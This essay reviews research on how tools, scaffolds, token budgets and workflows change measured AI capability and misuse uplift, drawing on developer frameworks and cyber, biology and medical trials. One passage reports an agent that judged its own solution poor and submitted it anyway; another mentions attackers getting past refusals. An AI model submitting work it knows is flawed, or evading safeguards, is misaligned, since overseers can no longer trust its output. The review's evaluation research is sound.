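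Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models, including old ones. If a new complementary tool had become available since the last report, the next one could reconsider a model that had looked safe without it. Anthropic also requires these reports to discuss any other factor that is material to the risk. Between reports, however, an extra analysis is triggered only when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or discovers that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A new outside tool could therefore go unexamined for up to six months, and its inclusion in the next report depends on whether the staff who write it notice the tool.

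### When a model contributes to harm

The new laws raise the question of how much of a harm to attribute to a model when other tools were also necessary. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and to serve as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Following SB 53, its definition of the risks to be managed includes the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. A model can contribute materially to a disaster it could not cause alone, so this definition can include harms that also depend on a user's equipment, helpers or other models.

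It gives less guidance on measuring the contribution. In the car example, the model adds 0.48 for an owner who already has spanners, and the spanners add 0.48 for an owner who already has the model. These contributions sum to 0.96, but the two aids together add only 0.60. When tools are complements, their contributions can't be divided into shares that sum to the whole. Both contributions are material, so a developer cannot dismiss its model's part by pointing out that the spanners were essential.

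The legal definition also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It starts at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the two more serious levels in the compliance framework describe almost the same abilities as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. If a smaller harm requires fewer outside resources, a model could help someone cause it before reaching an ability level that OpenAI chose with much larger harms in mind.

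The compliance framework allows in two ways for additions that OpenAI has not tested. First, OpenAI applies safety margins, as NIST's draft guideline also recommends, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Second, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. These could include the arrival of a cheap complement, if someone has foreseen it.

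### Fixed and moving baselines

Developers disagree more about whether the baseline should move than about whether to have one. With a moving baseline, small increases can add up unnoticed. Suppose all car owners have spanners, and six successive models raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal steps. Each model adds 0.08 to the chance of a finished repair. A developer that compared each model with the previous one and required safeguards at an uplift of 0.1 would never introduce them, even though the six models together add 0.48.

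A fixed date prevents this, but evaluators must then decide which tools to give the group with the model. OpenAI's threshold for novices gives the comparison group the tools of 2021 and doesn't say what the other group may use. Evaluators could limit that group to 2021 tools as well, or let it use everything now on sale. They could also give both groups today's tools, but that would abandon the 2021 baseline. These options can produce very different results if spanners, the electronic reader or both have come on sale since 2021.

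| New since 2021 | Both groups have 2021 tools | Only the model's users have today's tools | Both groups have today's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanners | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Reader | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Spanners and reader | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0 |

If both groups have the tools of 2021, the measured uplift is always 0.12, because the trial cannot detect later changes. If only the model's users have today's tools, the measured uplift includes the tools' effect as well as the model's. In the bottom row, the measured uplift is 0.60 even though the model adds nothing, since owners with spanners and a reader would do equally well without it.

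Anthropic's 2023 baseline mentions only AI models. On the most natural reading, the team can use today's other tools whether or not it has the new model, so equipment that became cheap in 2025 would not inflate the model's uplift. But that uplift would still reflect all of AI's progress since 2023, including abilities that competitors' models already offer. This is appropriate for judging how much AI as a whole has increased the danger, but misleading for judging whether withholding this particular model would prevent harm, since an attacker might use another one.

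A fixed baseline is also hard to reproduce. Search engines now return answers written by AI, so a comparison group that can search the web freely no longer has only the tools of 2021. Evaluators would have to block some tools that participants normally use, and over time the comparison group would become less like the people who might attempt the task.

A single document sometimes contains both dated and undated baselines. In the compliance framework, the lowest cyber level covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources", with no date. The lowest level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons compares the model with public information or search engines, also with no date, while the next level up compares it with the tools of 2021. As capable models become publicly available, the same help could fit both the lowest level, because anyone can get it elsewhere, and the next level,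 because nobody could have got it in 2021. OpenAI does not explain which level would apply.

Both companies also consider competitors when choosing safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule it out, because OpenAI measures the increase in risk against a world where the competitor's system is already available. A series of reductions could therefore each look too small to matter.

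In version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must still acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If it justifies proceeding partly by citing the risk from other developers' models, it must explain how it compares with those developers. If that argument plays a major role in a report, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

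GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

Comparing results with the past can also hide what AI contributes, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. The threshold depends partly on whether AI is dramatically accelerating progress. In July 2026 the company clarified that a model would not cross it if the overall pace stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, reasoning that the existing trend would then probably continue. That comparison suits a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it would work poorly for misuse. If garages closed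 and a model helped car owners do the same repairs themselves, the total number of repairs would stay the same, and a comparison with the previous year would show no uplift.

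## How much do test results change when a model gets tools and time?

Evaluators can measure how much a model's setup matters by testing the same model twice and changing only its tools, its scaffold, or how much work it may do before stopping. Researchers have made many such comparisons, mostly in software, mathematics and computer security, where a program can grade the results. Some additions raised scores greatly, some made no difference, and a few lowered them.

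### Counting tools as extra training

An early attempt to put these gains on a single scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it write many answers and pick the best. Different researchers had tried these on different benchmarks, so their raw scores weren't comparable. Davidson and colleagues instead asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the technique. They called this the compute-equivalent gain:

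CEG = C′ / C

where C is the computing power that went into training the model, and C′ is the amount that would have produced an equally good model without the technique.

One example in the review is Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Its tools therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20 on those tests. Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and teaching a model to use one typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as its original training. Running costs varied much more. Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem gave a gain of more than 26, but made each answer 200 times as expensive.

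Anthropic's former sixfold safety buffer was also measured in the scale of training, and on some benchmarks a single cheap tool produced a gain larger than the whole buffer. But a gain on one benchmark is a poor guide to the gain on another. One training method had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, could often establish only a minimum gain, and had little confidence in any individual estimate. They also didn't know how gains combine, so two techniques with gains of 20 each would not necessarily produce a gain of 400 together. They suggested that developers introduce safeguards before models reach the level of capability they consider dangerous, to leave room for later improvements.

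### Letting the model work for longer

An AI agent works by reading and writing tokens, which are words or parts of words. To keep tests affordable, evaluators limit how many tokens an agent may use, and an agent that runs out fails the task. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered in computer security tests, because most models got stuck long before they reached it.

That changed with the models of November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and the company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger token budgets than usual, up to 50 million per attempt in AISI's tests. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the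 success rate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same pattern from a study of multi-step cyberattack scenarios by Folkerts and colleagues (2026).

AISI illustrates how this could affect a threshold with a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. The first increase is cheap, though, as AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay much more because they need many tasks and several attempts at each, whereas an attacker may care about only one target. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to determine exact success rates.

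The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model has a given predicted success rate, usually 50 per cent. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* applied a stricter 80 per cent standard to short security tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60 per cent faster.

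AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. In its own security tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most to a threshold. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

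### Where extra time adds little

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a controlled comparison across several subjects, found more mixed results. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same simple scaffold and much larger budgets than benchmarks usually allow. Each model attempted every task ten times. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, with the spread after the ± sign.

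| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
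| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The small gains have different causes. The usual budget on the two software benchmarks is already large, which left little room for improvement. AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the table because most of that range is below the usual upper limit. On HealthBench, there was almost no improvement even with a budget 625 times as large. AISI suggests that extra work helps most where an agent can check it, for example by running the code it has written, and medical questions allow no such check.

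The large gains are also uncertain. Their spread is nearly as wide as their average, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so a better scaffold might produce larger gains with the same budget.

### Checking answers and starting again

McFadyen and colleagues also let each model submit many answers to the same problem. A program told the model whether each answer was right in half the runs and gave no feedback in the other half. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they raised it by 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

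A program that checks a model's answers is a complementary tool, and its value depends on whether a real user could have one. Someone writing software can run it to see whether it works, but someone following advice on an unfamiliar physical task may not know that a step has gone wrong until much later, if at all. Evaluators who tell a model when it is right may be giving it a tool that the user lacks.

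The scoring without feedback was also lenient, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

An agent can divide its budget among several attempts instead of making one long one. Splitting the same total budget ten ways raised the chance of at least one success from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench. It added only 3 to 6 percentage points on the mathematics and software benchmarks, because each attempt had a tenth of the budget and might run out before getting far. These figures assume that someone can identify the successful attempt.

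### Changing the scaffold

The most direct evidence on scaffolds comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, by the independent researcher Starace (2026). GAIA is a set of everyday research tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 of its questions, three times each, with three scaffolds. In the simplest, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, with the same model in all three roles. The third has the model write a complete plan before it uses any tools.

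On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the three-role scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained less than 2 points from the same switch, too little to distinguish from chance. The switch therefore shifted the gap between the two models by 26 points in Opus's favour.

Part of that shift may come from the tools rather than the scaffold, because the ReAct runs used a different web tool and had no text editor. Opus's 28-point gain also excludes runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gain to 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 22). To save money, Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which a serious user would probably leave on.

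More structure sometimes lowered scores. Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku 4.5, answered 23 per cent of the easier questions correctly when it had to plan first, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. Starace had predicted that planning would help with tasks that involve reading files, but found no reliable sign that it did. But the highest score on the harder questions, 86 per cent, came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold, which was also the cheapest combination at about $0.23 per correct answer.

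In a February note, METR (2026) found no clear benefit from switching from its own general-purpose scaffolds to the popular commercial products Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned to their own models. METR resampled its results many times. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and with GPT-5, Codex did so in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code more time to work, by quadrupling its budget to 32 million tokens, also hardly changed the result.

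METR notes that people mostly use both products while checking on the work as it runs. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user. Opus 4.5 once followed its plan to the last step, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. Someone watching could have corrected the second mistake. An automated test can therefore miss the value of a scaffold whose main complement is a human helper.

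Missing tools and faulty tests can affect results as much as the choice of scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues found that adding a missing tool often improved an agent's performance by more than 10 per cent. In one test, a scoring error led evaluators to underestimate a model by 16 per cent. Tools can also inflate a score. Agents with web access have found the answers to security challenges on blogs. A higher score after a tool is added may therefore mean that the agent has become more capable, or that the tool lets it bypass the skill being tested.

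A scaffold can change how safely a model behaves as well as what it can do. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored about 60,000 responses from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and flattery. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. A third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points (confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). The effect of this third scaffold varied by model. On the flattery test, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19. Much of the average drop may come from the test itself, because splitting up a multiple-choice question removed the options from most of what the copies received. Published work has also found risks in combining models that were each judged safe, and Gringras cites research suggesting that complex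 AI systems have properties their components lack.

### Do stronger models need the additions less?

Whether better models need additions such as tools and extra time less has so far depended on which one is added. Where they do need it less, the error in stand-alone tests should shrink as models improve.

Newer models make better use of a large budget. In an example from AISI, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, while the horizon at the frontier rose from 2 hours to 14. The proportional gains were similar, at sixfold and sevenfold, but the weaker model gained a little over 3 hours and the frontier gained 12. Measured in hours, time and ability are complements, so a test with a fixed token budget understates what a model can do by more as models improve.

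Separate attempts, by contrast, help a model less if it can recover from its own mistakes. On all five benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues studied, newer models tended to gain less from dividing their budget among ten attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models that showed this pattern did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

The results contradicted Starace's prediction that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Across Anthropic's three models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank with ability on the easier questions, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for Opus, the strongest model. Easy questions may leave a strong model little room to improve, although GPT-5.5 was also strong and gained little at either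 difficulty level. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its response to the three-role scaffold than its ability was.

A safety margin based on last year's models could therefore be too small to cover a larger token budget and larger than necessary to cover repeated attempts. Results also vary between tasks in ways that AISI's averages don't show. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

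### From a higher score to greater harm

These comparisons show that one score at one budget can badly understate what a model can do on digital tasks with a clear way to check the result. But nearly all of them estimate what the tool adds for someone who has the model, which is p(1,1) − p(1,0) in the notation of the car example. Uplift thresholds instead depend on p(1,1) − p(0,1), the model's added value for someone who already has the tool.

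The distinction matters a great deal for tools that people can use without a model, such as search engines and security programs. It hardly matters for a scaffold, which is useless without one. METR comes closest to supplying the missing comparison with people who have only the tools, since the people who set its task times generally have the same tools as the agents. But they are professionals with about five years' experience on average, so their times are weak evidence of what a novice could do with the tools alone.

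The human times are also less certain than a single figure suggests. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

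Even a precise time horizon would describe performance only on well-defined tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results a computer can score, and agents did worse on the messier ones. AISI notes that its short security tasks cover only some of the abilities that matter in a real cyberattack. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that such tests measure "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals". Armadin's agents had passed every public security benchmark within four weeks, but Slater still thought the field was far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

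These experiments also cover only the part of the work done on a computer. Trials with human participants are needed to show whether the gains carry over to physical work. None of the experiments measured how many people would attempt misuse or how much harm a successful attempt would do.

Most tests also give an agent a target with no active defenders, whereas a real organisation may notice an intruder and shut it out. A longer attempt seems purely helpful in these tests, but against a real organisation it also gives defenders more time to notice. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessments now need active defenders because models have become too capable for simpler settings. Such tests would cost much more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill, so the same model with the same tools could look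 dangerous against one team and harmless against another.

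## Do measured gains carry over into physical and organised work?

People using a model have to ask for an answer, judge it and act on it, and they can fail at any of these steps. The gain from a model may therefore be much smaller than its own score suggests, and it may grow if people find a better way of using the model. Two medical trials measured these effects with the same cases and marking scheme. Lin (2026) cites them in *Six misconceptions about large language models* to argue that evaluators should test the whole arrangement in which people use a model.

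### Two ways of giving doctors a model

In a late 2023 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their normal reference sites and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

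The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent. The estimated difference was 2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, it had a median score of 92 per cent. Its estimated advantage over the doctors without it was 16 points (interval 2 to 30).

A doctor who copied out GPT-4's answers would have gained far more than the doctors in the trial did. Doctors with the model did 1.03 times as well as doctors without it, but only 0.83 times as well as the model alone, by the ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. One likely reason is that the researchers had refined their prompt for the model-only runs, while the doctors had no training in prompting, and 29 of the 50 used such models less than once a month or had never used one. The more regular users gained 5 points, but the interval ran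 from −7 to 16, so experience may have made no difference.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, then changed how doctors used the model. They customised GPT-4 to give its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and criticise both. Seventy participants took part between December 2024 and January 2025. The average score with conventional resources alone was 75 per cent. The group that saw the model's opinion first averaged 85 per cent, a gain of about 10 points (interval 4.7 to 15). The other group answered with conventional resources, consulted the model, and then revised their answers. They averaged 82 per cent, a gain of about 7 points (4.0 to 9.6).

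The trial had no separate control group. The 75 per cent figure comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the model second. Their 7-point gain is therefore a difference between the same people's answers before and after they consulted the model, and some of it may come from looking at the case again. The 10-point gain is better evidence because it is a difference between two randomly assigned groups.

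Lin's conclusion that "The model did not change; the workflow did" is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have been updated between the trials. The doctors in the second trial also had more experience with AI, with 39 per cent using it every week, compared with 16 per cent in the first. A facilitator showed each group how to paste the whole case into the model. Any of these differences could explain part of the improvement.

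Still, GPT-4's score barely changed between the two trials, from 92 per cent to about 90, while the doctors' gain rose from 2 points to between 7 and 10. A stand-alone evaluation would have given nearly the same result both times. The larger gain seems to have come from a page of instructions, a demonstration and a fixed order of work, all of which were easy to provide.

Even with the new workflow, the doctors did no better than the model alone. They also influenced GPT-4, although it had instructions to reach its own view before considering theirs. When it could see a doctor's three diagnoses, all three reappeared in its list in 48 per cent of the sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. Among doctors who consulted the model second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 per cent of cases after the consultation.

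### One step inside an organised job

Gains have carried over more reliably where AI does one narrow job for people who already have the skills and equipment for the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of specialised systems that mark suspicious areas in medical images. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI support, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

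Both kinds of screening involve physical work, trained staff and an established routine. The AI improved one step in a process whose other steps already worked well, which is where the gain should be largest according to the multiplication in the car example. But both trials counted detections, an early step in the process, and neither measured whether fewer patients died, which also depends on treatment.

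An accurate AI model doesn't necessarily improve its users' performance, even on a narrow task. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78 per cent of them. The radiologists did no better on average with the model's help, because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident.

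Regular use of AI may also change the baseline, which is how well people work without it. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors who had routinely used AI in colonoscopies found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4 per cent before they started using it. The design can't rule out other causes. But if people do lose skills this way, the measured uplift will be larger in a later trial that takes the model away from half of its regular users, partly because those users have become worse at working without it.

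### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Biology studies have found one large effect and one null result. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which people without relevant expertise wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet. The null result comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which novices did laboratory work instead of writing instructions. The tasks were a safe stand-in for work that could be misused.

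| | AISI | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Non-experts, number not given | 153 people with minimal laboratory experience |
| Models | Frontier models, not named, from a report covering releases up to October 2025 | Leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, June to August 2025 |
| Model group could use | A frontier model, other resources not stated | The models, the internet and an equipped laboratory |
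| Comparison group could use | The internet | The internet and an equipped laboratory |
| Outcome | Writing feasible instructions | Completing all three core laboratory tasks |
| Result | 4.7 times the odds | 5.2 per cent with a model, 6.6 per cent without |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate |

AISI gives the odds ratio without the success rates, so it is hard to tell how many more people succeeded with a model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10 in 100 people wrote feasible instructions with only the internet, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34 in 100 did so with a model. If 50 in 100 succeeded with only the internet, about 82 in 100 would succeed with a model.

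Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could not ask anyone else for help. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. All of them had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The comparison group could search the web and watch videos, but not use AI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

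Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. There were still signs of a smaller benefit. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

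These results are compatible with AISI's, because better instructions add little if a later step remains the bottleneck.

Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a large gain in work done entirely on a computer. It tested 10 people without a scientific background on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience on longer computer tasks. People with models were about four times as accurate as those without (interval 2.6 to 6.9). As in the medical trials, the models alone often did better than the people using them.

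AISI also reports, without giving figures, that novices have succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the one task where enough people succeeded to check. Even a real link would be weak evidence that the model helped, because people whose work is going well have more reason to keep asking questions.

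### Where the novices got stuck

The obvious explanation for the null result is that text can't teach manual skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work.

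In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) complicated this explanation. The reanalysis used the participants' conversations and notebooks to reconstruct what had happened in one of the tasks. The task began with a choice that people could work out entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so the laboratory work seemed to have stopped the rest.

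The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both the right and the wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Counting only those 29, the success rate in the laboratory was 41 per cent, about twice the rate implied by the original count. The models had often given bad advice at the step where they should have been most useful.

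The 41 per cent may be too high an estimate for the whole group, because people who spotted the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. The car example had the same problem of shared skill. But the reanalysis still changes what to expect of newer models, since better advice would have changed little if manual skill had been the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

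### What a null result can rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant still puts limits on the size of the effect. Based on the counts in the laboratory trial, the effect of having a model on the completion rate was probably between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of participants would finish without a model and 27 per cent with one. That 15-point gain is hard to reconcile with the trial's results.

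The trial provides much weaker evidence about a smaller gain. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished in either group, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect if models had doubled the odds of finishing. A gain of 7 points would also matter, since it would roughly double the number of people who finish.

The trial also held the other tools fixed, so it measured what a model adds for a novice who works alone and already has the internet and an equipped laboratory. Nobody in the trial had a model without the laboratory, or a model with a skilled helper, so the results can't show whether a model complements either one. It is also unclear which way this biases the estimate. Supplying the laboratory and materials removed obstacles that would stop most novices, with or without a model. Forbidding outside help and leaving out specialised software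 may have reduced the model's contribution. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case, or as an estimate for models with additional tools built around them.

Models and tools also change faster than researchers can run trials. Four new frontier models came out while the experiment was under way, according to one of its researchers, writing for METR (2026). After a model's release, outside companies may need months to build products that make it more useful. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, on the assumption that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. That assumption fails for models whose weights anyone can download.

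Larger trials are possible before a model is released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a pre-release study that recruited 527 teams of non-specialists to compare a frontier model against internet access. The organisers tried to balance AI experience across the groups. The medical trials suggest this was sensible, because practice with a model may be one of the additions that make it useful.

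Safeguards can also affect the result. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports on a trial for the UK institute with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and people with technical training 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, so the trial partly measured the safeguards, whereas the laboratory trial had switched the filters off. An attacker who gets past the refusals, or uses a model that has none, might gain more than the RAND participants did. The speeds also leave out everyone who failed, so they can't show whether AI enabled more people to finish.

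These results provide little evidence about experts working together. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns a team with expert support, while the laboratory trial tested novices working alone. A null result for novices therefore can't show that a model is below the team threshold. According to METR, trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

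### Weapons software in a simulator

For conventional weapons, the recent public evidence is further from physical work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports tests in which models wrote flight software for a simulated drone. In one group of tests, average success across all settings ranged from less than 1 per cent for the weakest of five models to 20 per cent for the strongest. The strongest model did well in the easiest setting, but the hardest settings were mostly unsolved.

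These tests did not measure uplift, meaning how much a model would add to a person's work, because no engineers attempted the tasks with or without a model. A skilled engineer might correct a model's mistakes and do much better than its score suggests, while someone with no training might be unable to use even good software. The evaluators also supplied the simulator, which is itself a tool, and the results don't show how well the models would have done without it.

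Anthropic acknowledges that nothing replaces testing on real hardware. To argue that the danger is already real, it relies instead on staff who investigate misuse and have found people using models for this kind of work. Those cases show that people are trying and seem to find the models useful, but they don't provide a baseline either. Anthropic also argues that future progress on the tests will translate into real improvements, because stronger models pass where weaker ones fail. That pattern shows that the tests can rank models, which is useful for tracking progress, but it can't show how much of a simulated gain would carry over to real hardware.

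Anthropic also expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. Better software may therefore do little for a group that lacks both, but it could do much more for an army that already has drones, trained operators and workshops.

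## What happened when armies combined cheap additions with existing weapons?

Armies have often had expensive weapons and trained people but lacked something cheap that would make them more useful. Four cases are well documented: American tanks in Normandy, Chad's war with Libya, Islamic State's drones, and the war in Ukraine. Showing that anyone had underestimated one of these combinations takes both a dramatic result and a record of what experts thought of the weapon, or of the addition, before the two were combined.

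### Hedgerow cutters in Normandy, 1944

The American tanks that landed in Normandy in June 1944 had the guns and armour that the infantry needed, but often couldn't reach the fighting. The bocage, a patchwork of small fields enclosed by hedgerows, began about ten miles inland. *Busting the Bocage* (Doubler, 1988) describes banks of earth up to 15 feet high, with a thick hedge growing on top. Tanks exposed their thin undersides when they climbed the larger banks, and were easy targets if they stayed on the road.

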